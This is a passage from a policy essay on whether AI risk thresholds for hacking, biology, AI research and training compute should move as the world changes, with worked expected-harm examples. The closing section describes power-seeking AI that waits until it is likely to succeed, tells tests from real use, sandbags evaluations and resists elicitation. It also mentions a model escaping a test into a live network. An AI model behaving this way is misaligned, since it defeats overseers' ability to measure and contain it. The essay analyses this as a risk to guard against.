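Neither level's definition mentions other developers. Anterola and colleagues classify both levels as descriptions of what a model can do, with no comparison to a world without that model. If the new model in the 2028 case fits the description of High, it counts as High no matter how many similar models people can download.

Someone still has to decide what "reasonably hardened" means. AISI's Zero Energy network, which had automated protection but nobody monitoring it, might qualify by 2025 standards. If ordinary networks improve, the same controls may seem weak, and a model that can defeat only those controls might no longer count as High. The capability level that triggers restrictions would then rise along with the level needed to gain power over well-maintained networks. But the model could still break into a hospital whose defences hadn't changed since 2025. Keeping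 the 2025 meaning would protect the hospital, but it would also restrict a skill that gives little power over better-run organisations.

A model can also cross a fixed level after its release. OpenAI tests models with the best available *scaffolds*, software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. It treats each test result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A better scaffold could therefore take an unchanged model past High a year later.

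Anthropic has no written threshold for hacking. According to Anterola and colleagues, it wrote in its 2025 policy that the right level was not yet clear, then dropped the category in its 2026 rewrite. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skill. Without a written threshold, outsiders have little basis for predicting when the company will impose such a restriction again.

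OpenAI still used its levels in the autumn of 2026, though it had begun to add to them. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model. The 2025 text had called for halting further development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

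When early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it met new security requirements. OpenAI said that it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

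One of the new requirements uses a simpler threshold. OpenAI monitors this kind of training, and all tests that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Staff can compare a new model directly with Sol, which stays the same while the rest of the world changes. But unless OpenAI revises the rule, it will eventually cover almost every model the company trains. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

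### A world without AI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy sets a harm-based threshold for hacking, which a model crosses if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Uplift* means an improvement in what someone can do, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

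A rival's release can't lower uplift measured this way, because the world used for comparison contains no such models. In the 2028 case, the developer couldn't point to criminals' existing access to a similar model as evidence that its own adds nothing.

Better defences do affect uplift, though not always in the direction one would expect. Take an attacker with a skill level of 10 who reaches 30 with the model's help, and use the ratio form with m at 2:

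| Strength of the defence | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 20 | 20% | 69% | 49 points |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 7 points |

Doubling the defence makes every attack less likely to succeed but increases the uplift, because an unaided attacker's chance of success falls more than an aided attacker's. Only a much stronger defence makes the uplift small. A developer that looked only at uplift might conclude that its model had become more dangerous even though defences had improved.

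These figures assume that defenders are equally strong with and without AI. But if AI doubled their strength, a world without AI would have a defence of 10. An unaided attacker would then succeed 50% of the time against the old defence, and an aided attacker would succeed 69% of the time against the new one, so the uplift is 19 points instead of 49. Both comparisons are reasonable, so a policy has to specify which one it uses.

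California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a similar baseline in one clause. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same information as its model's answer, but not to a competitor's model that gives the same answer.

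A world without AI becomes harder to study as people use AI more. In Hong and colleagues' trial, one group of novices worked without AI models. By 2028, novices in such a group might have spent years learning from AI before the trial began, and much of what they found online might be AI-generated.

### A past year

OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for biology. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021" would. OpenAI also limits the dangers it tracks to those that people couldn't bring about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Under this rule, the spread of AI models is no reason to stop tracking biology.

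A 2021 baseline suits biology fairly well, because the level of capability that confers power there hardly changes as the skill spreads. It would suit hacking less well, because the rule would have to ignore any improvement after 2021 in what unaided attackers or defenders could do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses 2023 as its baseline for weapons that nobody has made before. The threshold concerns a well-funded team that could design and use such a weapon with the model's help. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote specifies that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model therefore can't be judged harmless just because models released since then already offer similar help.

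For AI research, the baseline is a rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, for several months in a row, brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks).

Anthropic's threshold for AI research used to refer to particular years as well. Under the February 2026 policy, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant AI progress. The difference matters because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

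Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, which names no years, progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase and that the trend would lead to further acceleration. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

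Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. At twice the rate, the increase in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The condition about AI's help keeps the baseline from rising as AI speeds up progress. Suppose AI makes progress 20% faster each year. The rule would never trigger if the baseline were updated annually, because no year would be twice as fast as the one before. Measured against the first year, though, progress would be about twice as fast after four years.

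This depends on Anthropic deciding correctly when AI's help became significant. If it treated a year of AI-assisted progress as an ordinary one, the threshold would rise by mistake. Such judgements are already difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

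### An amount of computing power

Governments have often chosen which AI models to regulate by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

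Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to reach the EU's limit.

Heim and Koessler consider the computing power used to train a model the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. More of it usually makes a model more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. The amount also roughly follows cost, so a high limit spares small developers. But Heim and Koessler call it a crude measure of danger, because a limit can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. They would therefore use tests of the selected models to help determine which safeguards to require.

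There are reasons to move a computing-power limit in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the limit. But better algorithms and cheaper computing power also let more small developers reach the limit, which is a reason to raise it, because the rule becomes more burdensome and harder to enforce. Evidence that the models it covers pose little risk is another reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add two factors that could point either way: how many malicious people can and want to use AI, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures.

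If the computing power needed for a fixed ability halves every nine months, it falls to a tenth in two and a half years. To keep covering that ability, the EU would have to lower its limit from 10^25 operations to 10^24. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth continues, the EU would have to raise its limit 32-fold over the same period, to 3.2 × 10^26, to cover only the leading models. If it left the limit unchanged, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would fall below the limit in about two and a half years.

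The definition of what counts toward the computing threshold also needs revision. The EU's guidance includes the computing power that developers use to improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would exclude it, because in 2024 it was usually about 1% of the total and many customers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. Yet they cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as using five to 20 times the training compute would. The case for excluding this computing power has probably weakened now that OpenAI plans training runs after the main one that are large enough to put on hold for safety reasons.

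The United States has already tried to keep a limit like this up to date. It restricted exports of fast computers, which other countries could use to design weapons. Under rules from 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia a computer that performed more than 7 billion theoretical operations per second. The limit for military buyers was 2 billion. The government raised the civilian limit to 12.3 billion in 1999 and to 190 billion by 2002, 27 times the 1996 figure. Officials said they raised the limits mainly because ordinary commercial computers had reached the old ones or soon would.

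The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, criticised how officials had justified the changes. In 1998 it found that a study behind the 1996 limits lacked evidence that such computers had become impossible to control, and did not assess how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. In 2000 the GAO warned that buyers could link many permitted machines to match the performance of a restricted one. In 2002 it found that officials had again not fully analysed the military uses of the faster computers or the effect on national security.

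Officials had mainly asked whether other countries could get the computers anyway. If they could, requiring a licence would hurt American exporters and achieve little, which is a good reason to drop the requirement. But a computer that can help design a weapon can still do so when every university has one. A government that raises a limit only because a technology has become common may be right that control has failed and still be unprepared for what people do with the technology.

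### The most advanced models of the day

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with *high-impact capabilities*, which match or exceed those recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Toner calls this a frontier target. Officials can presume that a model meets the definition if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, and the Commission can change that amount as technology develops.

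The definition alone would not cover the model in the 2028 case, because the leading models would be far ahead of it by then. That might be reasonable if everyone's defences had kept up with the leading models, but in this case many small hospitals' defences have not.

The compute threshold can partly fill this gap. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, officials would still presume that it posed systemic risk, although its developer could try to persuade the Commission otherwise. A developer that reached the same skill with less computing power would probably avoid both tests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice that an unremarkable model still had a dangerous skill.

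### What other developers have released

The remaining rules directly account for competitors. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools and models create. In the 2028 case, the new model's marginal risk could be close to zero, since a criminal who can't use it would download the existing one.

OpenAI allows for this in its framework. Another developer may release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, which would increase the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

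- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause changes the safeguards but not the capability levels, so the model would still count as High. This helps outsiders because they can see that OpenAI considers the skill dangerous and has decided to weaken the safeguards for it. If OpenAI raised the threshold for High instead, the skill might disappear from its reports.

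The situation the clause describes may already have arisen for hacking. Anthropic's researchers reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build complete attacks by itself. That sounds close to OpenAI's description of its High level. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the time, largely because of what its own models had done, so a company that is allowed to relax its rules won't necessarily do so.

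Anthropic went further when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. Under an earlier version, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The aim was to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

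The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. To guard against AI helping with known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic says it will keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now, and it expects this to meet its recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ more on automated AI research. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its internal AI work, tests of its models and reports that outsiders review. These steps might achieve the recommended level of safety, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will.

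Competitors' behaviour can make Anthropic's safeguards stricter as well as looser, because some of its commitments depend on other companies raising their standards. Anthropic will aim to follow the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. However, each company might still wait for the others to go first.

Anthropic still compares the help a model gives with new biological weapons to the help that 2023 models gave, so a competitor's release doesn't move the baseline and make the model look safer. But how much Anthropic promises to do about the danger has become conditional.

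### When each release excuses the next

Allowing each model because it adds little to existing risk can seem sensible every time and still let the total risk grow too high. Suppose people would accept at most 20% more risk than they face today, and a rule lets each developer add up to 5% to whatever risk exists when it releases a model. Three releases at the limit raise the risk by about 16%, a fourth takes the increase past 20%, and by the fifteenth the risk has more than doubled. This can happen even though every developer follows the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

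A rule that measured the total against today's risk would have stopped the fourth release. It would also have put the whole burden of restraint on the fourth developer, after three competitors had used up nearly all the allowance. That developer could fairly complain that its model was no more dangerous than theirs.

Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Suppose three companies' filters block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. If the first two only have to be stricter than the third, both could drop to 81%. The first company would then let through 19% instead of 1%. This could help criminals who didn't know about the third company's model, or who would find the other two companies' models more useful. Each reduction could still seem to add little risk, because criminals might have used the third company's model anyway.

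OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer stops this decline only just above the level of the weakest competitor. If that competitor publishes a model's weights, users can probably remove its safeguards, so almost any filter would meet this condition. The main remaining limit is then the condition about overall risk. OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition, and it could find each of several reductions too small to matter. Public acknowledgement of each reduction would at least let outsiders assess their combined effect.

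In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, mostly taken from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which in the researchers' view "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". They also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why.

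They propose that each company state in advance how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, so that anyone can see if it later accepts more. All 12 companies scored below 25% on this. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, but that was before it rewrote its policy in 2026. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company that behaves more carefully than its policy requires gets no credit for it.

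The wording of a company's policy can also have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a particular safeguard risks a fine if it fails to provide it, but a violation is harder to prove if the company promises only to adjust to its competitors' behaviour. The law may therefore give companies a reason to write clauses that allow drift.

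The policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged that Anthropic's rewrite abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risks are acceptable, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions the company had made for safety, including its delay of Mythos and its strict filters for biology. Those decisions are evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but they don't restore the commitment. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but it isn't required to.

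Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company under more financial pressure, or with a smaller lead, might decide differently under the same policy.

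Amodei also called for a law that would require developers to assess risks before training new models or using them internally, and would let regulators block models whose risks they found unacceptable. Because the law would apply to all American developers, it could stop them from using one another's releases as an excuse. It would not bind developers in China, whose models Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. The regulator would have to decide whether to keep an American model restricted after a Chinese model with the same capabilities became available to everyone.

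## How to set a threshold that can move

To make that decision, a regulator would need to know how much harm the American model could still add and how much harm people are willing to accept. The regulator could fix the acceptable amount of harm in advance and, as the world changes, recalculate the level of skill that would cause that much harm.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose deriving limits on AI in this way. They start with a *risk threshold*, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation guidance, for example, allows a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely at most once per billion flight hours. The next step is to build a *risk model*, which traces the ways a capability could lead to harm. The last step is to set the *restriction threshold* at the level of capability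 where the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies had mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. A threshold set that way can be too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Starting from risk takes access and defences into account, so the restriction threshold can move while the tolerated harm stays the same.

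Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the restriction threshold but not determine it, because estimates for AI are still unreliable. A developer would rely mainly on tests of what its model can do and use the estimates to help choose the test result at which safeguards become necessary.

How much risk to tolerate is also a choice. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly chance of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

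### The expected-harm formula

The formula for misuse from Anterola and colleagues can serve as a simple risk model. If N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm per success, then:

E[H] = N × P × h

E[H] is the expected harm, meaning the average over many years like this one. The harm AI adds is the difference between the expected harm with AI and without it, summed over every kind of attack. This total is then adjusted for how the developer releases the model. Open release doubles the harm compared with public access through the developer's service, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts the harm by at least 90%.

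For a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, they calculate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. But they warn that their inputs are their own assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method, and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent checks. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

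The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, although such help is a main reason to raise a threshold. Anterola and colleagues estimated that if defenders' AI prevented 75% of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### A made-up case

Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added $80 million a year in losses from all models with a certain hacking skill, and each successful attack costs $50 million.

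| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill exists | 200 | 0.5% | $50 million |
| Attackers have the skill | 200 | 4% | $400 million |
| Attackers have it, defences have improved | 200 | 1.2% | $120 million |
| Attackers lack it, defences have improved | 200 | 0.2% | $20 million |
| Attackers have it, defences have improved, attempts have doubled | 400 | 1.2% | $240 million |

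At first the skill adds $350 million a year in harm, so the regulator restricts it. Better defences then reduce the harm with the skill to $120 million. The same defences also stop attackers who lack the skill, so the baseline, which is the harm without the skill, falls from $50 million to $20 million. The skill now adds $100 million, which is over the limit. If the regulator still used the old baseline, it would calculate an addition of only $70 million, which is within the limit.

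The old baseline measures whether people are worse off than before the skill existed. The new one measures how much harm a fully effective restriction would prevent today, which seems closer to what the regulator has to decide. But under the new baseline, as with uplift, better defences can make the rule stricter. Under the old baseline they can make it looser, because it lets harm from AI cancel out safety gains that people worked for.

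*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends something like the old baseline, comparing AI with the risks society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to compare each model only with existing models. Koessler and colleagues consider the right baseline unsettled for many AI risks, but insist that a rule must define its baseline clearly. For a lasting limit, the old baseline seems better because nobody can shift it by releasing another model. The regulator could still publish how much risk a model adds to the new baseline, to show what a decision to loosen the limit gives up.

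If the number of attempts doubles to 400, the harm rises to $240 million, which is $190 million above the old baseline. The improvement in defences then no longer justifies lifting the restriction. The limit allows only 216 attempts at this success rate, so an increase of about 8% from 200 attempts would exceed it.

To turn the tolerated harm into a level of skill, the regulator first finds the highest success rate it can accept:

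highest P = (baseline harm + tolerated addition) / (N × h)

With the old baseline and 200 attempts, the success rate is $130 million divided by $10 billion, or 1.3%. The ratio form then gives the skill level that produces this rate. If m is 2 and the original defence has a strength of 100, a 4% success rate corresponds to a skill level of about 20. The defence's strength must rise to about 185 to reduce that attacker's success rate to 1.2%.

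| Defence | Attempts | Baseline | Highest success rate allowed | Restriction threshold | Decision for a model at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Old | 1.3% | 11 | Restrict |
| 185 | 200 | Old | 1.3% | 21 | Allow |
| 185 | 200 | New | 1.0% | 19 | Restrict |
| 185 | 400 | Old | 0.65% | 15 | Restrict |

The model is the same in every row. The threshold rises when defences improve and falls when more people attack.

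### Who may move it

Deciding how much harm to tolerate means deciding what dangers other people must live with, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risks.

A regulator can't do the calculation alone. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in important systems. The regulator could reasonably set the tolerated harm, with independent assessors estimating the rest from information supplied by both developers and governments. A developer could adopt a stricter threshold for its own models at any time, but would need approval for a looser one.

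A threshold that several countries share is harder to change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses an agreement to build protections into AI chips and limit the size of computing clusters that lack them. Members would tighten the limit if they had trouble overseeing those clusters, and could loosen it if oversight worked well. But a country able to make its own chips could stop following the agreement, so members would have to keep renegotiating it.

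### Evidence that defences work

A regulator should base a decision to loosen a threshold on evidence that defences work, which is harder to get than evidence that they exist. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with harm from AI, such as whether it has active cyber defence and continuous training. These indicators could identify unprepared countries. But a hospital can have a training programme and still fail to update vulnerable software, so the regulator would also need to know how many security updates users have installed and how often attacks succeed.

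Tests can supply part of the evidence, but they need many more runs than developers might expect. If a model fails all ten attempts to enter a well-defended network, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1.3% would take about 229 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the price of one of AISI's hardest simulated attacks, those runs would cost about $38,000. They would also have to include a security team, which would probably cost more than the model.

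Records of real attacks are a useful check on the tests. Anterola and colleagues suggest using insurance claims, records of ransom payments and surveys of victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the added risk by assuming that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, which avoids mistaking slow adoption for good defence.

An average success rate can also hide people the change leaves exposed. Suppose 150 of the 200 attempts are against well-run companies and succeed 0.2% of the time, while the other 50 are against hospitals and succeed 4.2% of the time. The average is still 1.2%, which passes, but hospitals are no safer than before. The regulator could set a separate limit for hospitals. As a precedent, Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools,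 hospitals and prisons.

Some defences also last longer than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI could efficiently convert old, highly vulnerable code into more secure forms. The converted code keeps protecting a system after the project ends, whereas a security team protects a hospital only as long as someone pays for it. If the hospital disbands the team, the regulator should lower any threshold it raised because of the team.

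### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

In the made-up case, the skill adds $70 million a year if the new defences work and $350 million if they do not. If the regulator is 90% sure that they work, the expected addition is:

0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 350 = $98 million

That is over the limit. Loosening the restriction keeps the expected addition within $80 million only if the regulator is at least 96% sure of the defences. When the addition is that close to the limit, a small doubt about the defences is enough to justify keeping the restriction.

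Raman and colleagues suggest a test that builds in this caution. An evaluator estimates a range for how much a model helps and checks whether even the upper end is below the threshold. If the range overlaps the threshold, the evaluator collects more data. A regulator could require this test before loosening, but tighten whenever its best estimate exceeds the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a different rule, which triggers safeguards once a model's success rate on AISI's 32-step network is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its estimated range is above zero. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, give a range of roughly 3% to 56%. But under their method, even one success puts the lower end above zero, however many times the model fails. The first success therefore triggers safeguards, which is cautious but makes calculating the range unnecessary.

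Since developers can't recall published weights, a regulator could first allow access through the developer's own service, watch what happens for some months, and only then allow open release. If attempts rise faster than expected during the trial, the regulator can still tighten the rule.

Tightening a threshold quickly has drawbacks too. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, defenders also lost access to them. An emergency restriction could therefore take effect at once but expire after, say, 60 days unless assessors confirm the evidence. The regulator should also estimate a model's harms without factoring in its benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest accounting for large benefits by tolerating more risk instead, which lets the public see the trade-off.

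### Limits that should stay fixed

A movable threshold makes sense only if someone can measure what moves it. Hacking comes closest to meeting this condition, because attacks happen often and defenders can repair software quickly. Raman and colleagues suggest an adaptive approach for hacking but an earlier, firm limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because physical defences are often harder, slower and more expensive to build.

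Biology also lacks the data for the formula. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe N, P or h. Experts can estimate them, but nobody can check the estimates against a record of attacks. A regulator might still raise a biological limit after a large physical change, such as universal screening of synthetic DNA orders, but wider access to the skill would not be a reason to raise it.

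For the same reason, the rule should not exempt a biology model just because it is old. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would apply only lighter measures to open releases well below the frontier. This could work for hacking if defences have kept up, but not for biology.

AI research needs a different kind of limit. Anterola and colleagues think it is infeasible to model the harm, because automated research on this scale has no precedent. They would instead trigger safeguards if, for at least three months, a model made AI progress run at least five times faster than its trend over a fixed past period. They calculated that progress leading up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, well below the trigger.

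A threshold for persuasion would first need an agreed measure of harm. Koessler and colleagues note that harms such as disinformation are harder to count than deaths or financial losses. Until researchers can estimate what a given shift in voters' opinions costs, a formula in dollars would seem more precise than it is.

### When to review it

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, points out that the risk can change with a model's data, computing power or conditions of use, so an estimate made at release can become outdated.

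Hacking thresholds would need frequent review. If the length of hacking task that AI can handle keeps doubling every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research estimates, it will grow about 4.3-fold between yearly reviews, compared with about 44% between quarterly ones. Quarterly reviews could be short, with a full assessment once a year.

Some events should prompt a review without waiting for the next date:

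- An open-weight model matches the restricted skill.
- New software tools make an existing model much more capable.
- Someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards.
- The number of attempts approaches the level that would exceed the limit, which is 217 a year in the made-up case.

The period over which the regulator counts harm also matters. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months would fit companies' yearly planning, but warn that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A 12-month estimate could then leave out most of the harm from a model that someone had already begun using to develop one.

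### Gaming, verification and predictability

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate the risk as low. In the made-up case, a success rate of 1.2% adds $70 million and passes, while 1.4% adds $90 million and fails. An assessor under pressure could easily find reasons to prefer the lower number. Google DeepMind's policy leaves even more room for judgement. Stelling and colleagues point out that it commits the company to assessing risk "holistically" without specifying a method.

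One remedy is to settle the rules before anyone knows the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts should agree on a threshold while designing a test, not debate it afterward. A movable threshold can meet this condition if the regulator publishes the formula, baseline and data sources in advance and doesn't change them while assessing a model.

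Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. Regulators could also test the assessors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review.

A company can also add more harm without breaking the rule by dividing risks into more categories. If it split one kind of attack into two, each with its own $80 million allowance, it could add $160 million of harm. To prevent this, a regulator that adds categories must lower the limit for each one so that the total stays about the same. American rocket-launch rules kept the total about the same when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

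Verification is a harder problem, because honest assessors can disagree widely. Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a company's network. AISI's simulation gives 60%, while multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold gap as an open problem. In the made-up case, an error that large would matter far more than the choice of baseline.

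*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different events and let researchers update them as evidence arrives. Outsiders could then see which estimate had changed and by how much, but they would still need to check the evidence. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders can already verify a model's performance on a standard test, but would need access to the company to check how often the model's safeguards fail. They also note that no existing body can enforce a shared threshold across companies.

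Developers can reasonably complain that a moving threshold is hard to predict. A company might spend months training a model that is below the threshold at the start and above it at the end. Publishing the formula and the review dates would help, but nobody can give advance notice of a sudden rise in attacks.

Using two limits could reduce the disruption. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators in many industries must reduce risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose the AI regulator replaced its $80 million limit with limits of $40 million and $120 million. The disputed additions of $70 million and $100 million would both fall between them, so the developer could release the model but would have to keep improving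 its safeguards, whichever baseline the regulator used. Critics say this approach is vague and can stifle innovation, so the regulator would have to specify which improvements it expects.

Fixed thresholds can be gamed too, since a company can rewrite its policy or train its model to do badly on a known test. But they need fewer estimates and are easier for outsiders to check. A movable threshold is therefore worth using only where independent assessors have reliable data. If the developer supplies the estimates and decides when to loosen the threshold, a fixed limit that someone else reviews would be safer.

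### AI systems that seek power

The formula works much less well when the attacker is an AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* bases its estimates for misuse on historical rates and incident reports, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no "baseline" in the same sense. A regulator could set the baseline to zero, since no AI system has yet tried to take control of a society, but it would still have to estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm.

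Past attempts would be a poor guide to future ones. Criminals attack often, and many fail. A capable system might instead wait until it expected to win, for example until its chance of success reached 90%. There would then be no attempts for years, followed by one that would probably succeed. We could still multiply N by P, but we would have learned little about either from the years without attempts.

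Tests may also underestimate the chance of success. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Raman and colleagues add that advanced systems may be able to resist training meant to bring out hidden abilities. A criminal who uses a model usually can't make it perform badly in the developer's tests, but a system with its own reasons to hide a skill might perform badly on purpose.

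The possible harm is also too large for the method. If losing control would cost $100 trillion, a tolerated addition of $80 million a year allows a yearly chance of losing control of less than one in a million. Even if each test could stand for a whole year of real use, a developer would need about 3.7 million tests without a failure to show that the chance was low enough. Many people would refuse to put a price on permanently losing control. A movable threshold also assumes that people can correct a mistake, which they might not be able to do after a takeover.

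A limit with a wide margin seems more suitable here. For example, even if people agreed that no AI system should be able to copy itself, Raman and colleagues would set the threshold several levels below that ability. Such a margin doesn't require an estimate of how often systems will try to take power, though someone still has to judge how wide it should be.

Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. One such case occurred in 2026, when a model escaped a test and entered a company's live network. Records of these cases can show how often containment fails and what a system does next, but not how often a system capable of taking control would try to do so.
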